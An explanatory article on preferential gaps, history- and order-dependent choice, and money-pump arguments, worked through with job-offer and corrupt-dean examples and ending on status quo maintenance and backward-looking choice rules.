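# Static and dynamic preferences: when an agent's choices depend on the history and order of questions

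## What does it mean for a choice to depend on earlier questions?

In decision theory and economics, the preferences of an agent (a person, firm or machine) are its rankings of the options it might choose between. Elicitation means finding out those rankings by giving the agent choices or asking it questions. An investigator can ask about each set of options in isolation, as if nothing had come before and nothing will follow, which makes every answer a static choice. Or the investigator can observe dynamic choice, a series in which earlier choices affect what is later available or what the agent later chooses. The two methods can produce different rankings for the same agent, because an agent that remembers what it turned down earlier may treat a later offer differently.

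A person has two job offers, one at a bank (A) and one as a graphic artist (B). These two jobs come from the philosopher Ruth Chang's talk *How to make hard choices* (2023), which is about decisions in which neither option seems better. A− is the bank job at $500 a month less, and A+ is the bank job at $500 a month more.

She strictly prefers A to A−, which is the same desk and the same hours for less money, meaning that she takes A when only those two are on offer. Comparing A with B is harder, and she might not prefer either, because she is indifferent or because she has a preferential gap. She strictly prefers X to Y if she likes X at least as much as Y but doesn't like Y at least as much as X. She is indifferent if she likes each at least as much as the other. She has a preferential gap if she likes neither at least as much as the other, so she doesn't rank either one higher or rank them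 as equal. Preferences are complete when they have no gaps. Economists usually assume completeness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that people often get by without it. For example, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Indifference and a gap look much the same from outside, because in both cases she might take either job or toss a coin. You can tell them apart by improving one option a little and seeing whether that settles the choice. Chang called this the "small improvement test" in an interview with Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2021), where the improvement was an extra thousand dollars a year on one of two job offers. If the bank job and the artist's job were exactly equal to her, then A+, which she prefers to A, would also have to beat B. But the extra $500 a month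 brings her no nearer to deciding, so the jobs were never tied and she has a gap.

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares indifference with a preferential gap. A person choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will be indifferent between them. If a bill is added to one pot, she will prefer that pot, and if a bill is removed, she will prefer the other. But if she is choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. The essay concludes that indifference is sensitive to every sweetening and souring of the options, while a preferential gap is insensitive to some of them.

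Because the test requires only that some improvement fail to settle the choice, one such failure is enough to show a gap. An improvement that does settle the choice shows little, because a large enough raise would end almost anyone's hesitation. The person must also prefer A+ to A in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so an extra grain that fails to settle a choice doesn't show a gap.

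The reasoning is older than Chang's name for it. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, trace the version about preferences to a hint in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and to a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. One objection they report is that one career may be better, but the person doesn't know enough to see it. Another is that "better" may be a vague word, like "bald", so that it is indeterminate which of the usual relations holds. Both objections concern whether one career is in fact better than another, so they are much weaker against a claim that is only about an agent's preferences. If a small raise leaves her undecided, her preferences have a gap today, whether the cause is ignorance, vagueness or something deeper.

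Calling an attitude indifference doesn't settle whether it is indifference or a preferential gap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers someone who claims to be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. He replies that this "indifference" is as insensitive to sourings (small changes that make an option worse) as a preferential gap is. Under the small-improvement test, the attitude is a preferential gap.

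### Choice as a function of the options

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) rejects a common defence of completeness, which is that people do in the end choose. If preferences are complete, choosing x from the pair {x, y} shows that the person likes x at least as much as y. But an undecided person still has to take one of the two, so this inference fails once preferences can be incomplete, as Danan (2005) observes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*.

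To say more precisely what choices can and can't reveal, theorists use a choice function. It takes a set of options S and returns C(S), the options in S that the agent has not ruled out. C(S) always lies within S, and it is never empty unless S is. For an agent with gaps the natural rule is to keep every option to which she strictly prefers nothing else in the set. For the jobs that gives:

- C({A, A−}) = {A}
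- C({A, B}) = {A, B}
- C({A−, B}) = {A−, B}

Which of the surviving options she then takes is a separate matter, and she may as well toss a coin.

Gaps do affect C when the set grows. If A+ is added to {A, B}, she rules out A, because she prefers A+ to it, but she keeps B, so C({A+, A, B}) = {A+, B}. Had she been indifferent between A and B, she would have ruled out both in favor of A+, the better-paid bank job. An agent with a gap therefore violates property β, the textbook requirement that if two options are both chosen from a smaller set, then either both or neither are chosen from any larger set that contains it. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute the common belief that the preferences revealed by choices must be complete. They show that an observer may be able to tell indecision from indifference by relaxing the standard consistency axiom for choices,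 of which property β is one half. A later paper, *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022), applies their method to people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next.

Observing C(S) in the laboratory takes care because most experiments let a subject pick only one item. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 subjects choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximizing a utility function, and their choices typically revealed more than three indifferences. A design that forced a single pick would have made each of those indifferences look like a preference. Exact ties may well be more common among consumer goods than among careers.

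Everything so far concerns static choice, where C depends only on the set offered. To include the past, we can define the history h as the ordered record of the sets an agent has faced and what it took from each (S₁ and x₁, then S₂ and x₂, and so on). Then C(S | h) is what the agent has not ruled out in S, given h. The agent's choices are static if, for every S, C(S | h) is the same for all possible h, and history-dependent otherwise.

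Dependence on earlier questions is different from dependence on the rest of the menu, though the two are easy to confuse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Textbook theory counts this as inconsistent, but it doesn't involve history. Erna could make the same choices if each basket were the first she had been offered, and C(S) can describe them because the two baskets are different sets.

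### An order effect in numbers

Some agents respond both to the content of their history (which sets they were offered and what they chose) and to its order. For example, an agent might choose whichever available option it took most recently, whenever it is free to choose. If it has taken job A over job C and then job B over job C, it will take B when offered {A, B}. If those two earlier choices had come in the opposite order, it would take A, even though the content of its history would be the same.

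Other agents' choices depend on the content of earlier questions but not on their order. For example, an agent might follow the backward-looking rule of never taking an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy of this kind as protection against money pumps, which are sequences of offers that lead an agent, by its own preferences, to an outcome it ranks below another it could have had. To apply the rule, the agent needs to know which options it has refused, but not the order in which it refused them.

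The order of the questions still matters to such an agent, because the list is longer when a question is asked second than when the same question is asked first.

An agent has the job preferences above, follows the backward-looking rule, and chooses with equal probability whenever the rule allows either option. It faces two questions, {A−, B} and {A, B}. Each answer is a real choice, and a later choice replaces an earlier one.

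Suppose {A−, B} comes first. The agent has refused nothing yet and has no preference between the two, so it takes B with probability 1/2. The second question is {A, B}. The agent has already refused either A− or B, but neither A nor B is strictly worse than the option it refused, so it again takes B with probability 1/2.

Now suppose {A, B} comes first. With probability 1/2 the agent takes A and so turns down B. A− isn't strictly worse than B, so at {A−, B} the agent is still free and takes B half the time. With probability 1/2 it takes B instead and so turns down A. A− *is* strictly worse than A, so the agent must now refuse it, and it takes B for certain. Altogether:

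P(B from {A−, B}) = (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1) = 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4

When an agent is offered the same two options, the result is one half in one order and three quarters in the other, even though the agent's preferences have not changed. The pairs of answers show why the results differ.

| Taken from {A−, B} | Taken from {A, B} | Probability if {A−, B} comes first | Probability if {A, B} comes first |
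|---|---|---|---|
| A− | A | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A− | B | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | B | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Only the second and fourth rows change. The second row looks irrational because the agent takes A− over B and B over A, although it prefers A to A−. If those answers were strict preferences, they would form a cycle. But the outcome depends on the order of the choices. If the agent chooses A− over B first, it ends up with B, and it prefers none of the other jobs to B. If it chose B over A first, it would end up with A−, having turned down the same job at better pay. The rule blocks the combination only in this second order, where it would do harm.

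If an investigator shuffled the questions and didn't keep track of their order, they would find that the agent chose B from {A−, B} five times in eight. That rate doesn't match the agent's behavior in either condition, and it would look very much like a mild preference for B over A−, which the agent doesn't have.

### MacIver's question about utility

If answers can depend on the order of the questions, the standard way of measuring what people want has a problem. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences among lotteries can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. Transitivity means that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.

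The theorem suggests a way to measure a person's utilities. We can assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then ask whether she would rather have some middling option for certain or an even chance of the best and the worst. If she takes the certain option, its utility is at least 1/2, and the next question can raise the chance of the best outcome to 3/4. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow the option's utility to a range about a thousandth wide.

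In a short 2014 blog essay, *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, MacIver objects that these questions "have to be asked in actual time". The theorem treats preference as instantaneous, but the usual argument for obeying its axioms is that violators can lose money over a sequence of bets, which takes time. During that time, merely asking one question may change the answer to the next. He is challenging the assumption that choosers are logically omniscient, meaning that they have already thought through every consequence of their beliefs, which no actual person has done.

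His example uses Boolean formulae, which are statements built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A set of formulae is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false values makes them all true. Checking one assignment is quick, but finding out whether any assignment works can be impractical. Fifty variables already allow about a quadrillion assignments, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

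Someone is offered a choice between $100 for certain and $200 if a particular set of 1,000 formulae is satisfiable. She doesn't think an extra $100 is worth attempting the problem, so she takes the $100. Now suppose her first choice is instead between $100 for certain and $200 if *a specific assignment* she is given satisfies the formulae. This is worth checking, so she checks it, finds that it works, and takes the $200. If she is then asked the original question, she takes the $200 because she has already seen an assignment that works. In the notation above, C({$100, $200 if satisfiable}) contains only the $100 when the history is empty, and only the $200 after the easier question.

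MacIver traces the problem to transitivity. The bet on satisfiability pays whenever the bet on the particular assignment does, so anyone who prefers the second bet to $100 should also prefer the first to $100. But to be sure of satisfying transitivity in advance, the agent would have to find which of the countless possible assignments works before anyone mentioned it, and that would take an unreasonable amount of computation. She could instead stick to her first answer and always take the $100, which is consistent but gives up an easy profit whenever somebody hands her the solution. If she does neither, the utility function inferred from her choices depends on which questions she was asked and in what order.

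For the example to work, MacIver has to assume that she begins with enough doubt about whether the formulae are satisfiable. The offer doesn't require her to solve the problem before taking the bet. If she cares only about average winnings and thinks the formulae are more likely than not to be satisfiable, she should take the $200 bet from the start without examining them, and the order effect disappears.

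*NP-hardness in preference elicitation* (MacIver 2018) later restated the point without a sequence of questions. It has three options: a sure reward, a larger one if a particular assignment works, and a slightly larger one still if any assignment works. Say the rewards are $100, $200 and $210, and it costs $1 to check the assignment and $1,000 to solve the whole problem. If the assignment does work, MacIver's reasoning gives a cycle. The chooser takes the third option over the second because it pays more whenever the second pays, the second over the first because a check costs only a dollar, and the first over the third because solving the problem costs too much. Offered all three, she takes the third, since the second option identifies an assignment worth checking. If the second option is removed, she switches to the sure $100, even though she wasn't going to take the second option anyway.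 Here the hint comes from the menu, whereas in the 2014 essay it came from an earlier question.

How much this damages utility theory depends on what one thinks a preference is. Gustafsson suggests that to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to rank X above Y if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which doesn't store sums but has a procedure for working them out. MacIver's chooser is then like a calculator that keeps its old results and skips long calculations, so its answers depend on what was entered earlier. There is still a right answer, since the formulae are either satisfiable or not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other writers hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked, influenced by how the question is put. If they are right, there may be no underlying preference for a better questionnaire to find.

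The jobs are a harder case for the theory than the formulae. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists needing too much computation among the reasons a comparison may stay unresolved, so one could say MacIver's chooser has a gap of sorts. But unlimited computing power would close that gap, and her answers would no longer depend on the order. The agent with the two jobs would still take B half the time in one order and three quarters of the time in the other, even if it knew every theorem in mathematics.

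### Four things that resemble it

If we wipe that agent's memory between the two questions, the figure drops from three quarters back to a half. This drop is a fair sign of history dependence in the strict sense, and it helps separate history dependence from four other reasons a person might answer the same question differently on different days.

Random noise makes answers vary, but the odds of each answer are the same whatever came before. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that such fluctuations around complete preferences might explain why people choose x on some occasions and y on others. Learning changes what the agent believes about the options, as when MacIver's chooser finds out that the formulae are satisfiable. A friend could have told her this, with the same effect, without any earlier choice. A lasting change of taste alters the ranking itself,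 so someone who no longer likes banking will turn down bank jobs even if she forgets every earlier offer. Impatience reverses plans as a date approaches. Someone who in advance would choose to wait from day 30 to day 31 to get $110 instead of $100 may take the $100 when day 30 arrives, even though nobody has offered her anything in the meantime.

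## How can a sequence of trades exploit an agent?

An agent that ignored which offers it had already refused could turn down job A and later accept A−, the same job at lower pay. In a money-pump argument, someone makes offers in an order that causes such a loss and profits from it.

The best-known money pump exploits an agent whose preferences form a cycle. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published it in 1955, crediting Norman Dalkey, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* retells it with a corrupt dean. A candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could instead give him an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the higher rank costs him only $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters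 more to him than rank.

The candidate pays the dean $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. He preferred each new contract to the one he gave up, yet he now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

The bribes must be small enough that the candidate still wants each trade after paying for it. If they are, he prefers each row of this table after the first to the row above it, but also prefers the first row to the last.

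| Trades made | Final contract | Total bribes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full professor, $5,000 | $0 |
| 1 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

### Myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers

Suppose the candidate knows what the dean will offer and that the dean will give up at the first refusal. We can draw the candidate's situation as a decision tree, with a node for each offer and a branch for each answer. The tree has three nodes and four endpoints, which are the four rows of the table. Which endpoint he reaches depends on how he plans.

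A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the only one he would get, so he makes a series of static choices. He accepts all three offers and loses $60.

A naive chooser picks the outcome he would choose if every outcome he could reach were on offer at once, then starts towards it without considering whether he will stick to the plan. Cyclic preferences make that choice difficult, because whichever outcome he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson therefore uses a weaker rule, which drops an outcome only if some other outcome beats it and also beats everything that it beats. The full professorship for $60 beats only the associate professorship for $40. The free full professorship beats both, so the rule drops the $60 version and keeps the other three outcomes.

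The naive candidate might now aim for the associate professorship, which he reaches after two trades. At the third offer, the free full professorship is no longer available. He can only keep his current contract or pay another $20 for the full professorship. He prefers to pay, so he ends up with the one outcome he had ruled out at the start.

A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, which means predicting what he would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. He would pay at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave him with the full professorship for $60. He would rather stop at the assistant professorship for $20. He also prefers that outcome to keeping his original full professorship without paying anything, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

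The philosopher Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986, arguing that someone who sees which trades are coming can stop trading. The objection is serious because a money pump that works only on people who don't know what is coming shows little about their preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex has cyclic preferences among three types of computer. He makes three trades at a dollar each and ends up with his original computer and $97 of his $100. But Alex doesn't expect the offers, and anyone can lose money to a person who knows more than they do. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance.

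### Pumping a chooser with foresight

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz describes a money pump that meets this requirement. He had argued in 1995 that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences, but in 1997 he found that a small change to the offers removes the protection. The exploiter, a dean, has to repeat any offer the candidate refuses, and he makes three offers in all.

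The candidate's final contract now depends only on how many of the three offers he accepts, so the table still lists every possible outcome. He can reason backwards as before:

- At the last offer he would accept, whatever he held by then. One more trade moves him down a row, he prefers the lower row, and no further offers are coming.
- At the second offer he knows he will accept the last one. Accepting now therefore means one more trade in total than refusing, which again puts him a row lower, so he accepts.
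- At the first offer, accepting leads to three trades and refusing leads to two. He prefers the full professorship for $60 to the associate professorship for $40, so he accepts.

He predicts every step correctly and still pays $60 for the contract he started with. He could stop the simple pump by refusing a trade, but here refusing only skips one of the three trades. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with any number of offers and a cycle of any length, as long as the payments are never large enough to reverse a preference.

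The proof relies on a disputed assumption of backward induction, that the candidate trusts himself to choose rationally even after he has made an irrational choice. If it is irrational to refuse the first offer, then a candidate who has refused it has already made one mistake and might expect to make others. In Gustafsson's example, adapted here to the dean, the candidate predicts that if he accepts the first offer, he will foolishly refuse the other two and be left with the assistant professorship for $20. If he refuses the first offer, he will accept the other two and get the associate professorship for $40. He prefers the associate professorship, so he should refuse the first offer. The foolish refusals he predicts would therefore come only after he had irrationally accepted the first offer. To rule them out, we would have to assume that he trusts himself to choose rationally even after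 that mistake.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this difficulty by putting the payment first. The dean first asks for $20 to make no further offers and let the candidate keep his full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers him the associate professorship at no charge. If he refuses that too, the dean offers him the assistant professorship, also at no charge.

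At the third offer the candidate would take the assistant professorship, since he prefers it to the full one. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and he would take the associate one. At the first offer he is choosing between the full professorship for $20 and the associate professorship, and he pays the $20. He would have kept the same contract without paying if he had refused all three offers.

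Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, which allows a safer proof that doesn't assume the candidate would still trust himself after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The candidate would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so he would still trust himself. If it were also rational to refuse the second offer, he would expect to choose rationally at the third and end up as an assistant professor. But he prefers the associate professorship he would get by accepting the second offer, so refusing it is irrational and he would accept. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the associate professorship, which he likes less than the full professorship for $20, so refusing the first offer is irrational too.

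The exploiter can demand as much money as they like. If a one-cent difference in price never reverses any of the candidate's preferences, the dean can lengthen the series of offers, making each demand one cent higher than the next, until the first demand exceeds a million dollars.

In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty tries to exploit the agent without relying on backward induction. Suppose Alex owns one computer of each of three types. He can swap one of the first type for one of the third, swap one of the third for one of the second, and pay a small amount to swap one of the second for one of the first. Each swap improves his collection whether or not he makes the other two, so he can see that he should accept it without predicting his other choices. If he accepts all three, he has the same computers and less money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that this works only for goods that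 come in units, and only if the value of another unit doesn't depend on how many the agent already has. A person with two identical computers may well not want the second as much as the first. The reasoning also requires that no swap affect how sensibly Alex chooses later. The upfront pump needs none of these assumptions, so it is the stronger argument.

### Does a loss over time show a fault in the preferences?

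The candidate's preferences are the same at every offer, so a change of mind can't explain his loss. Gustafsson concludes that the fault lies in the structure of those preferences. One objection is that, at the first offer, the candidate couldn't really choose to keep the full professorship for free, because he couldn't make his later self refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that paying the $20 is sensible for someone with those preferences. But the only reason the candidate can't rely on his later self is that his preferences form a cycle.

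Gustafsson holds that a combination of preferences is irrational in every situation if it would force a person to act irrationally in even one possible situation. Otherwise two people with identical preferences could differ in rationality merely because one of them happened to meet such a dean. He doesn't claim that these deans are common.

Rabinowicz accepts that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited but doubts that this makes them irrational. He thinks we should judge a preference by its reasons as well as its results, and cycles can arise from ordinary reasons. In one of his examples, which comes from George Schumm, there are three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Some shades are too close to tell apart. The only visible difference between the first box and the second is that the second has a nicer blue ball. Likewise, the third box has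 a visibly nicer green ball than the second, and the first has a visibly nicer red ball than the third. Someone who goes by the differences she can see will prefer the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

He also gives an example about beliefs, in which a woman expects to be brainwashed soon into doubting something for which she has good evidence. She rightly refuses to let that future doubt guide what she believes now. But a bookmaker who offers her one set of bets today and another after the brainwashing can guarantee a profit, even though her present beliefs are reasonable. The comparison is imperfect because her beliefs, unlike the candidate's preferences, change between the bets. Still, it shows that an agent can be open to exploitation over time without any present fault.

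In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) examines an attempt to remove time from the argument. A diachronic pump spreads the agent's choices over time. Gustafsson (2013) proposed a synchronic version, in which the candidate chooses once from all three contracts. Whichever he picks, he prefers another. On this view, the dean only dramatizes the problem, which is that cyclic preferences don't determine a choice.

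Levy replies that preferences between pairs of options don't determine what someone prefers among three. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would seem cowardly. Faced with all three options, he can happily go to Rome. One might answer that "staying at home" is really two options, a cowardly one and an innocent one, so Maurice has no cycle. Levy accepts that this may be true of Maurice, but maintains that even someone with a genuine cycle could see the three-way choice differently and make it without regret. He concludes that neither kind of pump shows anything wrong with cyclic preferences.

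This is a fair point against the synchronic version, though Levy has no concrete example of a genuine cycle that behaves this way. In such a cycle, neither alternative alone would change how the person sees an option, but the two together would, and it is hard to think of a reason why. His argument is much weaker against the diachronic version. He relies partly on Schick's idea that a little forethought is enough to avoid exploitation, but Rabinowicz had already shown with his persistent exploiter that it isn't. Every offer in that pump is a choice between two things, so, as Rabinowicz points out, it makes no difference whether the candidate could choose sensibly among all three. Levy also suggests that the candidate could resolve beforehand to refuse the bad trades, but this works only if an earlier plan can bind a later choice.

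### Two pumps aimed at gaps

The pumps so far don't work on someone whose preferences have gaps but no cycles, such as the woman choosing between the bank job (A, or A− and A+ for the same job at lower and higher pay) and the artist's job (B). The LessWrong discussion thread *why not subagents* distinguishes two pumps for an agent like her. In both, she starts with A and can swap it for B, and only the second offer differs.

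| | Single-souring | Single-sweetening |
|---|---|---|
| She holds | A | A |
| First offer | B in exchange for A | B in exchange for A |
| Second offer, if she took B | A− in exchange for B | A+ in exchange for B |
| How she loses | Accepts both offers and has A− when she could have kept A | Refuses the first offer and has A when she could have had A+ |

An agent can suffer a single-souring loss without an exploiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Abraham can then reasonably set out for the mountain, and he can reasonably turn back when he reaches its foot. But if he does both, he saves Isaac but loses Isaac's trust, which is worse than never having set out.

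In these pumps, unlike the dean's, the agent's preferences don't lead her to the loss. The woman with the two jobs has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. If she tosses a coin at each offer, she ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and A− a quarter of the time. If she tosses coins in single-sweetening, she also ends up with A half the time, although A+ was available.

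Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to take every step. In a non-forcing pump, no step is irrational, but the agent isn't required to take all of them. The pump with repeated offers and the upfront pump are forcing for a candidate who reasons backwards. The dean's first pump isn't, because such a candidate refuses the second trade. Single-souring and single-sweetening are non-forcing, which makes them poor ways to make money. Someone running the single-souring pump may end up giving the woman B for A and making no money. He might not want that trade, and it doesn't harm her. In single-sweetening, she loses a raise she could have had but pays nobody.

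As with the candidate, it matters what she knows. One participant in *why not subagents* argues that if she doesn't know A+ is coming, missing it is no more of a blunder than failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The same participant points out that an agent who swaps only for things she strictly prefers never ends up with A− but always misses A+, so this simple defence works against one pump and fails against the other.

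### From a possible loss to irrational preferences

That she *might* lose doesn't yet show that her preferences are irrational. Gustafsson starts from the principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. Swapping A for B and then B for A− breaks that principle, so the sequence as a whole is irrational, even though neither swap looks irrational on its own.

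He needs an extra premise to get from an irrational sequence to an irrational choice, which he calls the Principle of Rational Decomposition. According to this principle, if an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order and she makes an irrational sequence of choices, then at least one of those choices was irrational. He argues that she can act only at particular moments, so a rule against a sequence doesn't help her unless it forbids a choice at one of those moments.

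He then asks which of the two swaps was the mistake. He says it can't be the second, because by then A is no longer available and she has no preference between the two remaining jobs. This relies on decision-tree separability, the disputed principle that what is rational at a choice depends only on what can still be reached from it. The first swap must therefore have been the mistake. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will in fact do later, so it was irrational to swap A for B even if she would have gone on to keep B.

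This argument faults a choice but not the gap itself. By this argument, she should be cautious and keep A, and if she does, the single-souring pump fails. To show that the gap itself is at fault, Gustafsson needs a pump that exploits her caution. Suppose she holds A and knows that she will get up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the process, and if she refuses them all, she keeps A.

1. A−, the bank job at $500 a month less
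2. A−−, the bank job at $1,000 a month less
3. B, the artist's job
4. B−, the artist's job on slightly worse terms

We have to assume that her gap is wide enough that she has no preference between A and B− or between A−− and B. Gustafsson argues that if a gap remains when one option is made worse, it should also remain when the other is made worse by some amount.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, since she has no preference between A and B−. At the third offer, she can take B for certain or refuse and risk ending up with B−. Refusing can't get her anything she prefers to B, so she accepts out of caution. The second offer is then a choice between A−− and B, and again she might accept or refuse. At the first offer, she can take A− for certain or refuse and risk A−−, with no chance of anything she prefers to A−. She accepts out of caution and gives up $500 a month, though she could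 have kept her salary by refusing all four offers.

This pump is forcing, but it depends heavily on her caution at the third offer, where her only reason to take B is that she might accept B− at the fourth. If she is certain that she would turn down B−, say because she always breaks ties in favor of A, that reason seems to disappear. Gustafsson replies that her certainty doesn't affect his argument for caution, because the argument assumed nothing about what she expects to do. He concedes that it would fail if her tie-breaking rule made it irrational for her to accept B−, but that would contradict decision-tree separability.

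His case against cycles also uses decision-tree separability, but the principle is harder for the candidate to give up. To keep his full professorship without paying in the upfront pump, the candidate has to refuse the assistant professorship at the third offer, even though he prefers it to the contract he holds. The woman with the two jobs never has to act against a preference. She can refuse B− at the fourth offer because she has just turned down the same job on better terms, and her preferences left that choice open.

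## Which uses of the past protect an agent from exploitation?

An agent with a preferential gap between two options can choose either without going against its preferences, so something else has to settle the choice. The agent might toss a coin, or it might go by what it already holds, what it has turned down, or what it expects to come next. None of these methods overrides a preference, but they lead to quite different results in the two money pumps that target such gaps.

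In both pumps, the woman starts with the bank job (A) and can swap it for the artist's job (B). She can then swap B for the bank job at lower pay (A−) in single-souring, or at higher pay (A+) in single-sweetening. She loses if she ends up with A− in single-souring or with A in single-sweetening.

### Tossing a coin each time

The simplest agent has no memory and tosses a fair coin whenever she has no preference. She ends up with A− a quarter of the time in single-souring and with A half the time in single-sweetening.

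A one-in-four chance of a loss adds up if somebody repeats the single-souring offers. Suppose each round starts from whatever job she then holds and ends with an offer of the same job on slightly worse terms, and that her gap is wide enough to keep her undecided throughout. After twenty rounds she should expect five losses, and her chance of avoiding them all is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Even so, these pumps are non-forcing, so nobody can force her to lose. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the economist Sami Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either. An opportunistic agent therefore never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

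Petersen proves that an agent can be unexploitable with neither memory nor foresight, at least when no chance events are involved, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. An exploiter can force such an agent through a series of swaps only if the agent strictly prefers each one, and if those swaps leave the agent worse off than it started, its preferences contain such a cycle. Opportunism is harder to achieve, and the coin-tosser doesn't have it.

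### Keeping what she has

Status quo maintenance is the rule of keeping what one has unless offered something one strictly prefers. It uses very little history, since two people with the same preferences and the same job will respond to an offer the same way, however they got the job.

Under this rule the woman refuses to swap A for B because she doesn't prefer B, so in single-souring she is certain to keep A. More generally, she swaps only for something she strictly prefers, and her preferences are transitive, so no series of swaps can leave her with something worse than she started with. John Wentworth, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes such an agent as a committee in which every member can veto a trade. One member might care mostly about pay and another about art, and she swaps only if neither objects.

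The economist Michael Mandler has defended the rule for two decades. Behavioral economists often explain people's attachment to what they own by letting their preferences change with their possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this turns one person with different possessions into several agents. The woman would then have one ranking at the bank and another in the artist's studio, and nobody could say whether moving from one to the other had made her better or worse off. Mandler instead proposes that her preferences stay the same but have gaps. Holding on to what she has is then consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect her to grow out of it.

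This has an odd consequence for what her choices look like. Suppose an observer watches her on three occasions:

- She holds A−, gets an offer of B, and keeps A−.
- She holds B, gets an offer of A, and keeps B.
- She holds A−, gets an offer of A, and takes A.

The corrupt dean couldn't make money from her, although the observer might conclude that she prefers A− to B, B to A, and A to A−, a cycle like the one that cost the candidate $60. To take her round the cycle, he would need her to swap A for B, B for A− and A− for A, but she makes only the last swap. The other two apparent preferences are refusals to trade, which occur only when she already holds the option she seems to prefer.

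It therefore matters whether "preference" means a person's own judgment of what is better for her (her psychological preference) or what her choices display (her revealed preference). The title of Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) refers to both. The woman's judgments are transitive but incomplete. Her choices are intransitive, though they are complete in the sense that she always ends up with something. Mandler's *The Rationality of Choice* (2025) argues that on either meaning an agent can violate the textbook axioms without leaving itself worse off, if it keeps the status quo until it is offered something unambiguously better.

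Mandler adds that such an agent will display several of the anomalies that behavioral economists have found, including the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Suppose she would leave the artist's job for the bank only if the bank raised its pay by $2,000 a month, and would leave the bank for the artist's job only if the bank cut her pay by $1,000 a month. She keeps whichever job she has if the change in bank pay falls between those figures. Estimates of what the artist's job is worth to her in bank pay would therefore differ by $3,000 a month, depending on which job she had when asked. Mandler counts this as a consequence of rationality, and one fixed set of judgments explains both estimates.

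"Without leaving itself worse off" is a modest standard, because it only means no worse off than before. In single-sweetening, an agent who follows status quo maintenance refuses B, so she is never offered A+ and is certain to keep A, whereas the coin-tosser gets A+ a quarter of the time. Status quo maintenance misses any improvement that an agent can reach only by first accepting an option she doesn't rank against her own.

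The rule also fails to protect her when she holds neither option. Suppose she has turned down A and resigned from the bank, and must now choose between B and A−. The rule gives her no guidance. If she tosses a coin, she has a 50% chance of returning to her old job for less money.

### Remembering what she has turned down

A woman who remembers her resignation has a reason to avoid A− even if she currently has no job. She can follow the backward-looking rule of never taking an option strictly worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down A, and A− is strictly worse than A, so she takes B.

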